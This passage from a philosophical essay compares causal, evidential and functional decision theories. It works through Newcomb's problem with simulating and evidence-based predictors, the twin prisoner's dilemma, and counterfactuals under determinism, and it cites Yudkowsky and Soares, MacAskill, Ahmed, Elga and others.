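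The simulation need not be perfect. If a fault reverses its result one time in a hundred, one-boxing inside the simulation raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000. The threshold rises only from 1/1001 to 1/981. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also argues that CDT can recommend one-boxing when the predictor simulates thoughts, but finds that randomising may sometimes be best if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations.

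A CDT agent who one-boxes for this reason still doesn't reason as FDT does. Cooper and colleagues point out that, on the simulation argument, she influences either her physical choice or the forecast but never both, whereas under approaches like FDT she influences both. She suspects that the predictor has yet to fill the box, without conceding that anyone can affect a box already filled. Neal notes that this suspicion may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, under which participants understand the setup and choose after the boxes are ready. Someone who insists on those rules could say that CDT recommends one-boxing in a different problem.

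The two ways of thinking can also lead to different acts. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin and is right 75% of the time. If the coin lands heads, it fills box B with probability one half. If the coin lands tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, and she has to decide how likely she is to be the simulation. *Halfers* say she learns nothing about the coin from finding herself facing the boxes. They give tails a probability of one half and split it evenly between the simulation and the real person, so the probability that she is the simulation is 1/4. *Thirders* count the expected number of choosers in each of three positions: the real person on heads, the real person on tails, and the simulation on tails. These numbers are equal, so they put the probability at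 1/3.

With $1,000 in box A, this makes no difference. If box A holds $400,000 instead, the halfer switches to two-boxing. The table shows how much better one-boxing is than two-boxing for each agent.

| | $1,000 in box A | $400,000 in box A |
|---|---|---|
| FDT | $499,000 | $100,000 |
| CDT, thirder (*q* = 1/3) | $332,667 | $66,667 |
| CDT, halfer (*q* = 1/4) | $249,250 | −$50,000 |

With the larger amount in box A, the CDT halfer takes both boxes, while the CDT thirder and FDT take one. A result by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, which Cooper and colleagues restate, explains why the thirder and FDT agree. It shows that when all the dependence runs through exact copies, CDT combined with thirding always permits the policy that looks best in advance. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to a wide range of predictors, but they also find cases where the forecast jumps as the agent's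 policy changes and no reasonable way of assigning credence makes CDT fit the best policy. The halfer and the thirder may both know every logical truth and still disagree about how to divide belief among the places one might occupy.

### Doubts about the simulation

This argument doesn't apply to an agent who is certain that she is real. Facing a simulating predictor, she sets *q* to zero, and under CDT she should take both boxes. Schwarz expresses the same certainty in the comments below his post. When a commenter suggested that a blackmail victim might be merely hypothetical, depending on whether she pays, Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself.

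One ground for such confidence is consciousness. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. A detailed enough simulation of a person would then be conscious. He acknowledges the alternative view that the simulation would be a "zombie" that behaves like a person but experiences nothing. Someone who holds that view and knows she is conscious can conclude that she is not the simulation. Neal would then treat the forecast like one based on statistics about people who resemble her and take both boxes.

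The simulation would go through the same reasoning and also take both boxes, so the predictor would leave box B empty. That does not make the real person's reasoning unsound, because her premise that she is conscious is true, while the simulation's is false. But she has to be very sure that the simulation isn't conscious. Suppose that, if it were, she would consider herself equally likely to be the simulation or the real person. CDT then recommends one-boxing if she thinks the probability that the simulation is conscious is more than about 0.2%. FDT recommends one-boxing whatever she thinks about consciousness, because two things can compute the same function without being conscious, as two pocket calculators do.

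A simulation might also not share the real person's goals. Aaronson describes the two as "tethered together" with common interests, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post that defends one-boxing on the same grounds, has to assume that the simulation would act for its real counterpart's benefit rather than its own. The post concedes that this may be a weak point. Running the same program does not guarantee shared interests. If the program's goal is "money for Ann", then Ann and her simulation want the same thing. If its goal is "money for me", each wants money for itself, and the simulation has no reason to enrich Ann. A wholly selfish CDT agent therefore takes both boxes even if she thinks she is probably the simulation. But slight concern for the real person can be enough to change her choice. At even odds, and if simulated money is worth nothing to her, she one-boxes as long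 as she values a dollar for the real person at more than a thousandth of a dollar for herself.

She also can't be sure that a simulation exists, since the predictor may be relying on other evidence about her. If she would again split her credence evenly given a simulation, a 0.2% credence that the predictor runs one is enough to favor one-boxing. Neal mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that there is a simulation but no real participant and no money at the end. This possibility makes little difference to the calculation, because neither act gains or loses anything if the simulation has no real counterpart. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, one-boxing still has the higher expected payoff as long as a simulation has more than a one in a thousand chance of having a counterpart.

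With a simulating predictor and the usual amounts of money, CDT and FDT recommend the same act if the agent takes seriously the possibility that she is the simulation and cares at least a little about the real person. The disagreement returns if she learns that she is the real person. Suppose the predictor announces that a green lamp hangs above the real boxes and that its simulations leave the lamp out. Solo and Duo both ignore lamps, so the forecast is as accurate as before. Before the agent looks up, CDT recommends taking one box. Once she sees the lamp, she is certain that she is the real person, and CDT recommends taking both.

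Strictly, FDT now has her vary her function's output for a scene with a lamp, while the predictor ran the function on a scene without one. Schwarz asks how an FDT agent can know whether changing her function's answer to one problem would change its answer to another. The contingent supposition settles that question here. Before she saw the lamp, she already knew every logical truth, including Solo's output for each scene. If she is the kind of agent who takes one box under a lamp, she runs Solo, and Solo also took one box in the predictor's simulation, so one-boxing is still worth $1,000,000.

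## Predictors that rely on physical evidence

A predictor can forecast the agent's choice without running a copy of her. It might use her birthplace, her facial expression, a brain scan, or an argument about how she reasons. Any of these methods might have a good track record, and the agent may not know which one the predictor used. CDT recommends the same choice in every case, but FDT's recommendation depends on the method.

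Let *d* be the probability that box B is full supposing that she takes one box, minus the probability that it is full supposing that she takes both. One-boxing gains her *d* × $1,000,000 and costs her the $1,000 in box A, so it is better when *d* exceeds 0.001. The value of *d* depends on the theory, because each theory interprets the supposition differently. Under CDT, *d* is zero because her act has no effect on the box (setting aside any chance that she is a simulation). Under EDT, *d* measures how strong her act is as evidence about the forecast. Under FDT, it measures how much the forecast would change if her decision function returned a different output.

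| What the predictor uses | CDT | FDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her birthplace or a gene | Two boxes | Two boxes | One box, unless she knows her birthplace or has seen her genes |
| Her facial expression | Two boxes | One box if her face shows what she has concluded, otherwise two | One box, unless she knows how she looked |
| A scan of her brain | Two boxes | One box if the predictor works out from the scan what she will decide, otherwise two | One box, unless she knows what the scan showed |
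| A model of her reasoning | Two boxes | One box | One box |

### Birthplace and genes

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Suppose the two groups are the same size, nine in ten Scots take one box, nine in ten English people take both, and the predictor fills box B for Scots only.

CDT recommends two-boxing, since nothing the agent does now can change where she was born. FDT also recommends two-boxing, because a birth certificate is not a calculation of what she will decide. If her decision function had returned a different output, she would still have been born in the same town, and the predictor would have made the same forecast. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states the general rule that FDT agrees with CDT when the agent's act is the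 only thing that depends on her decision function.

EDT's advice depends on what the agent knows about her birthplace. If she is a foundling who has no idea where she was born, she can treat one-boxing as evidence that she is 90% likely to be Scottish. One-boxing is then worth $900,000 to her and two-boxing $101,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing. If she knows she is English, she knows that box B is empty whatever she does, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Her birthplace screens off her act from the forecast, which means that once she knows where she was born, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast.

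Knowing more logic doesn't change what CDT or FDT recommends here, because a person's birthplace can't be derived from logic, and even someone who struggles with arithmetic can see that hers is fixed. So the two theories agree about a limited reasoner who doesn't know what her own function will return, although they disagreed about an omniscient agent whose program the predictor had copied. Whether they disagree depends on whether the predictor and the agent share a computation, not on how much the agent knows.

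A predictor that uses genes works in much the same way. *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a blog post, credits Caspar Oesterheld with a case called the Two-Boxing Gene, in which most two-boxers carry a certain gene and the predictor puts the million in box B for people without it. CDT and FDT both recommend two-boxing. FDT does so even if the gene influences which decision function a person has, because the agent varies her function's output while holding her genes fixed. Schwarz's contingent supposition, "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", can support either choice. If the agent conditions on it, she probably lacks the gene and should take one box. If she instead intervenes on which program she has, her genes don't change and she should take both.

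Statistics about a group can also include people who reason as the agent does. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski imagines that 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that is connected to why a Scottish agent two-boxes. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, theirs might have too, and the statistics for Scots would have been different. Demski adds that a 10% change may not be enough to alter the prediction. But FDT recommends one-boxing as soon as *d* exceeds 0.001, so a chance slightly above one in a thousand that those Scots would change the prediction is enough. FDT is therefore sure to agree with CDT only when the statistics come from people whose choices are unrelated to reasoning like hers.

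### Faces and brain scans

An anxious expression might be more common among two-boxers. A predictor who relies on it is using the same sort of evidence as one who relies on birthplace, and both CDT and FDT recommend two-boxing. But suppose the agent heard the rules on her way in, has already thought the problem through, and shows her conclusion on her face. Her expression would have been different if her decision function had returned a different output, so FDT recommends one-boxing. CDT still recommends two-boxing once the predictor has seen her.

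Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. A CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying once she is safe. She knows this in advance, so she can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver leaves her behind. The driver can predict her decision without knowing any decision theory, because the agent has already worked it out herself and her face shows it.

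MacAskill also mentions a predictor who knows how the agent has acted before. If the agent faced the same two boxes last year, with the same beliefs and goals, her choice then was an output of the function she is running now, so a forecast based on that choice depends on the function. If the predictor knows only that she has always been careful with money, the evidence is statistical. In another of MacAskill's examples, the predictor paints the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle not to pick the box up. This forecast relies on her weakness for green and would be the same whatever her reasoning concluded, so FDT recommends two-boxing.

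Topper suggests that the predictor might analyse the agent with a brain scanner, and he draws an arrow from her decision function to the forecast. The arrow belongs there if the predictor maps her brain in detail and works out what such a brain will do in front of the boxes, because the forecast then depends on her function. It does not belong there if the predictor only measures one region that tends to be larger in two-boxers, which is no different in principle from asking where she was born.

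A third predictor might search a catalogue of old brain scans for the one most like the agent's, then predict that the agent will choose as that person did. If the two brains are so alike that they work through the problem in the same way, that person's choice is an output of the agent's own function, computed by someone else. If the brains match only in the size of one region, the choice is just a fact about another person. CDT recommends two-boxing however the predictor uses the scan.

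### Models of her reasoning

A predictor can model the agent's reasoning without simulating her brain. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the model to be a mental picture or some notes on scratch paper. Suppose the predictor learns that the agent follows CDT exactly. It writes out CDT's calculation on half a page, sees that the answer is two-boxing, and leaves box B empty. The prediction matches the agent's choice because both result from the same calculation.

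With a 99% accurate forecast of this kind, *d* is 0.98 under both FDT and EDT, and both recommend one-boxing. CDT recommends two-boxing. A predictor that simulates the agent gives CDT a reason to one-box, because she may wonder whether she is the simulation. That reason is absent here, since she can hardly wonder whether she is half a page of notes. CDT and FDT therefore disagree more sharply about this predictor than about one that runs a copy of her, and they would still recommend different acts if she knew every theorem.

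### Does FDT recommend one-boxing often enough?

MacAskill objects that a predictor could forecast the agent's choice in many ways, and that in the vast majority of them it neither runs nor represents her algorithm. FDT would then recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. But the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate FDT, and MacAskill doubts that this intuition ever depended much on the predictor's method. He also points out that a predictor only has to be slightly better than chance to create the problem. With the usual amounts of money, EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

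In comments on the critique, several people replied that two-boxing is right when the predictor relies on nationality, and one said that FDT would be worrying if it recommended anything else. Demski distinguishes *evidential* Newcomb problems, where the agent's act is evidence about the forecast, from *functional* ones, where the forecast depends on her function. He sees no reason for FDT to recommend one-boxing in a problem that is only evidential. But he has some sympathy with the objection. He thinks FDT recommends two-boxing more often than its supporters would like, and he would treat such cases as requirements for a future account of counterfactuals.

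The figures for the Scots and the English support the commenters. Among the English, one-boxers get nothing and two-boxers get $1,000. Among Scots, one-boxers get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000. One-boxers do better overall, averaging $900,000 to the two-boxers' $101,000, only because a larger share of them are Scottish.

A causal decision theorist will say that the same is true of a predictor who models reasoning, since two-boxers still do better among people with the same contents in box B. To resist this, a supporter of FDT has to say that the agent has some control over the forecast that she does not have over her birthplace. The two sides disagree about exactly that, so the commenters' reply shows that FDT is consistent but gives a causal decision theorist no new reason to accept it.

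The objection also matters less in practice than it seems to, because the agent rarely knows which method the predictor used. Suppose that a weighted coin decided between two predictors. One models her reasoning with 99% accuracy, and the other looks only at her birthplace, with statistics that do not depend on reasoning like hers. Let *m* be her credence that the first one made the forecast, and let *b* be the probability that box B is full if the second one did. Under FDT, her options are worth:

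> One-boxing: *m* × $990,000 + (1 − *m*) × *b* × $1,000,000
>
> Two-boxing: *m* × $11,000 + (1 − *m*) × (*b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

When we subtract the second line from the first, the terms containing *b* cancel, and the advantage of one-boxing is *m* × $980,000 − $1,000. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing when *m* is more than 1/980, or about 0.1%. Under CDT, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of *m*.

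| Credence that the predictor models her reasoning | Advantage of one-boxing under FDT | Advantage of one-boxing under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.1% | −$20 | −$1,000 |
| 1% | $8,800 | −$1,000 |
| 50% | $489,000 | −$1,000 |
| 100% | $979,000 | −$1,000 |

Her uncertainty here can be entirely empirical, since she may know what every program returns on every input and still not know how the coin landed. CDT and FDT still recommend opposite choices over almost the whole range of *m*, and the gap between them widens as shared computation becomes more likely.

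People usually state Newcomb's problem without explaining how the predictor works, specifying only that it has been right 99% of the time. A predictor probably couldn't achieve that using birthplaces, so *m* should be far above 0.1%. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing in the usual version of the problem, even if MacAskill is right that most possible prediction methods are unrelated to the agent's algorithm.

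### Jumps between similar predictors

MacAskill also argues that FDT's advice can change abruptly between nearly identical cases. He imagines a physical process, S, that gives an agent a tendency to one-box and also puts money in box B. According to FDT, the correlation between one-boxing and the money is merely statistical, so the agent should take both boxes. Now suppose that S no longer affects the box directly, but somebody looks at S, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts the money in. MacAskill expects supporters of FDT to recommend one-boxing here because someone is making a prediction, and he finds it arbitrary that a person in the chain should matter so much. That person might only partly understand what she is doing, or not understand it at all. We could also make S gradually more like a predictor, and at some point a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's advice.

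One commenter, who worked at MIRI, denied that adding the person makes a difference. On the simplest graph, S comes before the agent's decision whether or not anyone looks at it, so FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases. That seems right if the person reads S directly, as she would read a thermometer. But if she has to work out what an agent with S would conclude about the boxes, she is modelling the agent's reasoning, and FDT recommends one-boxing. FDT would also recommend one-boxing if a machine had made the calculation.

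On the gradual sequence, the same commenter said that sudden changes in advice are normal. For example, as the price of one hotel gradually rises, a traveller should at some point switch to another. Demski added that CDT's advice can also change suddenly when an agent is unsure which of two causal structures she is in and the odds shift slightly.

The comparison with hotels is slightly unfair to MacAskill. At the point where the traveller switches, the two hotels are about equally good, so a small mistake matters little to her. But if a predictor either computes the agent's function or does not, one small change to S raises the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $979,000. An agent who is unsure whether S computes her function avoids this jump, because the advantage rises smoothly with *m* and passes zero when *m* is 1/980.

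Someone who knew every theorem and every physical detail of S would not have this uncertainty. If there is a sharp line, she knows which side of it S is on, and her valuation jumps at that line. FDT could avoid this jump only if subjunctive dependence came in degrees, as it might if a cruder model of her reasoning matched her function on fewer problems.

MacAskill's own alternative, global CDT, has to draw a similar line. It applies CDT to characters and dispositions as well as acts. On this view, two-boxing is the right act in Newcomb's problem, but a one-boxer may be the right sort of person to be. Becoming a one-boxer will cause the million to appear if the predictor is about to model the agent's reasoning, but not if it is about to look up her birthplace. So global CDT's advice about what sort of person to become also has to change somewhere as one kind of predictor gradually turns into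 the other. Its line is easier to find, though, because researchers could train some people to one-box and see whether the predictions changed.

### Which processes compute the same function

FDT's advice also depends on which physical processes compute which functions, and MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about this. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the sign means "negative" abroad, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, whereas if it means "positive", the two calculators do the same computation in different notation. MacAskill thinks that there are only two physical processes, and that what they compute depends on how someone interprets the displays. If the same is true of the agent and a simulation of her, FDT recommends one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing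 under another.

A commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic: each answer on one corresponds to exactly one answer on the other. Anyone who sees 7336 on the ordinary calculator can infer that the foreign one shows −7336, whatever the sign means. If a simulation of the agent answers in French, she can compare "one box" paired with "une boîte" against "two boxes" paired with "deux boîtes", and prefer the first pair. This reply deals with the calculators. The predictor's rule for filling box B already connects each of the simulation's outputs with an amount of money, so nobody has to decide what the French words mean.

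It doesn't deal with another of MacAskill's examples. Most accounts of physical computation match the states of a process with the steps of a computation, and there are many ways to match them, so part of the US economy might happen to match the FDT algorithm. An agent who supposed that the algorithm returned a different output would then have to imagine a different economy, and that difference could matter far more to her than the money in the boxes. Counting isomorphic algorithms as the same makes this problem worse, because more processes will match the algorithm.

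Demski agrees that a successful account must not have this consequence. He thinks there have to be facts about which computations are running, partly because he would use them to judge whether an organism is suffering. But that is only a reason to want such facts, not evidence that they exist.

A stricter standard that required a match on more than one input might exclude the economy. Two calculators agree on every sum that anyone enters, but the economy presumably matches the agent's algorithm on only one run. If she had faced a different problem, the economy would have carried on unchanged. A good predictor would still meet the standard, because it could have forecast her choices in other problems too. However, FDT would need a rule for how many inputs must match and which translations between outputs are allowed.

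MacAskill says that without an account of subjunctive dependence, FDT is less a new decision theory than "a promissory note". Demski replies that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. He imagines a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself, and suggests that the robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than that the two are causally independent. But an engineer could force the robot's arm to make a different move and see that the simulation's move stayed the same. CDT's graph is therefore easier to check, since nobody can perform that experiment on the output of a mathematical function.

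Demski had also argued that CDT needs mathematical counterfactuals of its own, because physics is ultimately mathematics. He withdrew the argument after a commenter pointed out that we can take a mathematical description of a physical system, change its state and calculate what follows.

Logical omniscience may make it harder to say what FDT recommends. An ordinary agent will never notice that part of the economy could be matched with her algorithm. An agent who knew every theorem and had a full physical description of the world would see all the possible matchings, and would need a principled reason to ignore nearly all of them. A CDT agent needs no such reason, because she considers only what her act causes.

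## Twins in a prisoner's dilemma

MacAskill's odd matchings make it hard to say which processes compute the agent's function. An exact copy of the agent removes most of that doubt, because any sensible standard will count two duplicates in identical rooms as computing the same thing. We can test CDT and FDT on such a copy with a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the four payoffs the temptation (for defecting alone), the reward (for joint cooperation), the punishment (for joint defection) and the sucker's payoff (for cooperating alone).

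In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the other player is the agent's psychological twin. Both players know that they reason in the same way, and neither choice affects the other. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Newcomb's problem has the same four payoffs in the same places, and David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems share a structure. If the twin cooperates, the agent gets a million dollars, just as she does if the predictor has filled box B. If the agent defects, she adds $1,000, as she would by taking box A. The twin's choice serves as a prediction of the agent's. It need not come first, since all that matters is that the agent can't affect it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021) makes the likeness plainer with a version in which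 each twin either sends the other a million dollars or takes a thousand for herself.

A CDT agent defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000. An FDT agent asks which choice the reasoning she shares with her twin should lead to. If it leads to cooperation, both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000, so she cooperates.

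A CDT agent facing a simulating predictor in Newcomb's problem may take one box because she might be the simulation, whose choice fills the box for a real person she cares about. This argument does not carry over to twins. A twin may be equally unsure which player she is, but whichever she is, cooperating costs her $1,000 and gives the other player the million. Under CDT she would cooperate if she valued a dollar for her twin more than a tenth of a cent for herself, but then the table would no longer describe what she wants.

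### Exact duplicates

Suppose the world is deterministic, so that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. A machine copies the agent atom for atom and puts the agent and the copy in identical, sealed rooms light-years apart. Carlsmith, whose twins are computer programs, emphasizes how strange it is that whatever one twin writes on her whiteboard also appears on the other's, and that no reward could help her make the boards differ. He concludes that people can "control" events with which they have no causal interaction, and that CDT is wrong.

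A logically omniscient agent in one of these rooms knows what every possible physical state would lead to under every possible set of laws, but she may not know which state she is in. Say she thinks it 60% likely that she and her duplicate are in a state that leads to cooperation. The calculation is then the same as for the agent who was unsure whether she ran Solo or Duo. Under CDT, cooperating is worth $600,000 and defecting is worth $601,000, so CDT recommends defecting, while FDT recommends cooperating. The theories disagree even though she has no logical uncertainty and is certain that the two acts will match. An ordinary person could be just as certain that the acts will match, since this follows from the symmetry of the rooms without any calculation.

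CDT values cooperating at $600,000, which looks odd because the agent knows that she will receive exactly a million dollars if she cooperates. A causal decision theorist can reply that the $600,000 is an average over the things the agent can't affect, and that it is meant for comparing her options, not for forecasting her payoff. Whatever those things are, defecting causes her to be $1,000 richer.

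Supporters of FDT often object that this comparison uses outcomes that cannot occur. The twins never choose differently, they argue, so the agent should rule out the two cells of the table where they do and choose between the other two. A comment on Carlsmith's essay shows that impossibility alone cannot justify discarding the mismatched outcomes while keeping both matched ones. Suppose both programs in fact defect. Then mutual cooperation is also inconsistent with the program that was copied, and only one cell is left. The premise that this program cooperated leads to a contradiction, and a contradiction implies everything, so one could prove from it both that the twin would have cooperated too and that the twin would still have defected.

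If the agent is self-ignorant, the argument works under EDT but not under CDT or FDT. She knows that the twins will make the same choice, but for all she knows, they might both cooperate or both defect. EDT therefore recommends cooperating, because it would be excellent news about her twin. CDT and FDT recommendations depend on what would happen if she acted in a certain way, and what might be true for all she knows doesn't settle that.

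Another comment on the essay rejects the question. Two atoms with the same starting positions and velocities move in the same way, but nobody says that atoms choose where to go, and perhaps duplicates don't choose what to do. If so, no decision theory applies to them. A reply points out that we can describe a chess program as electrons obeying physical laws or as a procedure that moves a bishop to threaten a queen. Choosing is part of the second description, and the program still has to search for its move even though physics fixes the result.

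### What would have been different

Suppose both duplicates defect, and one later wonders what would have happened if she had cooperated. The laws and the earlier state of the world together imply that she defects. So in any world where she cooperates, either the past or the laws are different.

Lewis's answer was to change the laws very slightly and very late. Arif Ahmed explains the account in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of a paper he published in 2014. To evaluate "if she had done A", we look at the possible worlds most like ours in which she does A. Those worlds match ours exactly until shortly before the act, when a "small miracle" occurs, meaning an inconspicuous violation of our laws. Afterwards everything follows our laws again. Ahmed's example is Richard Nixon deciding whether to press the button on his washing machine. If he doesn't press it, the nearest world in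 which he does might be one where a single extra neuron fires in his brain. In that world his clothes are clean an hour later, so whether they are clean depends on whether he presses the button.

On the small-miracle account, for one twin to cooperate instead of defecting, a neuron would have to fire in that twin's brain. This changes nothing in the other twin's room, light-years away, so the other twin still defects. For both to cooperate, a second miracle would have to occur there. The account therefore supports CDT's assumption that the other twin's act stays fixed.

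We could instead keep the laws and change the past, so that the agent was in a slightly different state at every moment before the machine copied her. If the copying was still perfect, her twin came from the same altered original and would also have cooperated. But some altered pasts contain a faulty copying machine instead, so this approach needs a rule about which changes to prefer. FDT changes the output of the function rather than a physical fact.

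| What differs if she cooperates | What the twin does | Could it be true, logically speaking? |
|---|---|---|
| The laws, briefly, inside her brain | Defects | Yes |
| The past, from before the copying | Cooperates, if the copying is still perfect | Yes |
| The output of the shared function | Cooperates | No |

A logically omniscient agent can consider either of the first two suppositions without contradiction, and they lead to opposite choices. Both are about contingent facts, so the dispute about the twin does not depend on whether she can imagine mathematics being otherwise. She cannot derive from any theorem which one to use.

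### Bets on the past and on the laws

Ahmed uses small miracles to argue against CDT. He imagines Suzie, who believes both that determinism is true and that she is free. She must take one of two bets on a proposition, P, about the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC. P is true if that state, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that Suzie now lowers her hand.

| | P is true | P is false |
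|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand (first bet) | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Lower her hand (second bet) | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

A miracle in Suzie's brain would not change the distant past, so P is equally probable on either supposition. The first bet is $9 better whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends it. But if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, and if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. Suzie knows this whether or not she can calculate anything about that ancient Christmas. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false because it advises her to take a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

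The ancient state of the world plays the same role here as the twin, and a committed causal decision theorist will treat both cases like Newcomb's problem. Schwarz does not share Ahmed's intuition about the bet on the past. He objects that Ahmed's informal wording of P, on which the past causes the agent to lower her hand, implies that she will lower it, so the truth of P may be within her control. Ahmed's exact statement of P avoids this problem because it mentions only the state of the world on one day and the actual laws.

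Schwarz does agree with Ahmed about bets on the laws of nature. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) describes such a bet. An agent thinks that D, a deterministic theory such as a version of Newtonian mechanics, is probably true. She can raise her hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and she cares only about being right. She should obviously endorse D.

CDT with small miracles gives the wrong answer. Suppose she is 90% confident in D and thinks that, whether or not D is true, she is 50% likely to raise her hand, which would endorse D. If D is true and she is not going to raise it, then raising it would take a miracle, which would make D false. So "if I endorsed D, I would be right" holds only if D is true and she is going to endorse it (45%). "If I denied D, I would be right" holds if D is false (10%), or if D is true and only a miracle could keep her hand down (45%).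 CDT therefore favors denying D, by 55% to 45%. The gap always equals her probability that D is false, so however confident she is in D, short of certainty, CDT with small miracles recommends betting against it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, acknowledge the problem but attribute it to this way of evaluating counterfactuals, not to CDT itself.

Elga proves that no other way of supposing an act gives causal decision theorists everything they want. His second case resembles Newcomb's problem. Let H be the claim that the state of the world at the start of 1900, combined with D, implies that the agent raises her hand. She gets a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping her hand down. She can't affect H, so by causal reasoning she should keep her hand down.

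Now write P_raise and P_lower for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand or keeps it down. If her hand is up and D is true, then H must be true, so P_raise(D) can't exceed P_raise(H). If her hand is down and H is true, then D must be false, so P_lower(H) can't exceed P_lower(not-D). To recommend taking the bonus however large the main prize, a theory must make P_raise(H) no greater than P_lower(H). To recommend endorsing D, it must make P_raise(D) greater than P_lower(not-D). Put together, these requirements give:

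> P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H) ≤ P_lower(H) ≤ P_lower(not-D) < P_raise(D)

No number is smaller than itself, so at least one requirement must be dropped. The proof assumes that the agent gives probability zero to every logically impossible combination, even under a supposition, so it does not rely on any limit to her logical abilities.

Some philosophers would drop that assumption. Elga lists several, including Schwarz, who have explored counterfactuals that involve impossible worlds. An agent could then hold both the past and the laws fixed while imagining the act that they rule out. Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) shows why this is attractive. We have no control over a twin's past act or over the laws, so it seems that we should hold both fixed. But a causal decision theorist who did so would be supposing contradictions, and could no longer object to FDT for doing the same.

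Another proposal, by Boris Kment and roughly summarised by Elga, might lead CDT to cooperate. Kment would evaluate each option on the assumption that choosing it is compatible with every truth beyond the agent's influence, including the laws, the perfect copying and whatever the twin does. Cooperating is compatible with all of these only if the twin cooperates, so cooperation seems to be worth the full million under this proposal. The proposal might still recommend taking both boxes against a fallible human predictor, because a mistaken prediction is compatible with the laws.

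Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, defends CDT while keeping both verdicts. She treats the laws as an excellent predictor of the agent's acts and denies that the agent must use the same probabilities for both of Elga's bets. Learning the prizes may change what the agent expects to do, and therefore her probability for anything correlated with her act. If the two bets change her probabilities in different ways, Elga's chain compares numbers that belong to different sets of probabilities. Fusco also points out that the agent doesn't know for certain that D is true, and doesn't know what D predicts about her hand because she lacks the detailed facts about the initial conditions. Both kinds of ignorance are empirical, so learning every theorem would not remove them.

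Fusco's defence doesn't change CDT's advice about the twin. Defecting is $1,000 better whatever probability a CDT agent gives to defecting, so becoming surer that she will defect only makes her surer that her twin will too. Elga's proof doesn't refute that advice either, because the payoffs in the twin's dilemma don't depend on the laws. But the proof does weaken one argument for CDT, that its suppositions are clear and FDT's are obscure, because causal decision theorists also disagree about what to suppose in a deterministic world.

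### Two graphs of the same twin

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows where the two theories' models differ. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each event in an ordinary causal graph, and this node represents the rule that generates the event. The agent's act, *D*, has a parent, *D̃*, which is her decision rule and determines how she acts given what she sees. The twin's act, *T*, likewise has a parent, *T̃*, and the agent's utility, *U*, depends on both acts.

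The two players have identical source code, and a computer turns each copy into a working decision rule. In the physical graph, the code is a common cause, with an arrow to each player's rule. Intervening on the agent's rule changes only what her own computer produces, so her twin's rule stays the same. In the logical graph, intervening on her rule changes what the code produces on every computer that runs it. An arrow therefore runs from her rule to her twin's, and her rule affects both players' acts.

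In these graphs, EDT still conditions on the act and CDT still intervenes on it, using the physical graph. MacDermott and colleagues propose a new formula for FDT:

> FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)], in the logical graph

FDT differs from CDT in two ways here. It sets the rule without conditioning on observations, which makes it updateless, and it uses the logical graph. Changing CDT in only one of these ways gives two more theories, one for each change.

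| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT (sets the rule, physical graph) | One box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT (sets the act, logical graph) | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT treats Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma differently, although Lewis's argument treats them as the same problem. The payoffs and the dominance argument are the same in both, but the causal connections between the players differ. Newcomb's predictor studies the agent, so a different decision rule would physically cause a different forecast, whereas the twin doesn't study anyone, so the agent's rule has no such effect on the twin's choice. The description of FDT as an updateless version of CDT, which was Carlsmith's starting point in his exchange with Garrabrant, is therefore incomplete,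 because being updateless is enough for one-boxing but not for cooperating with a twin.

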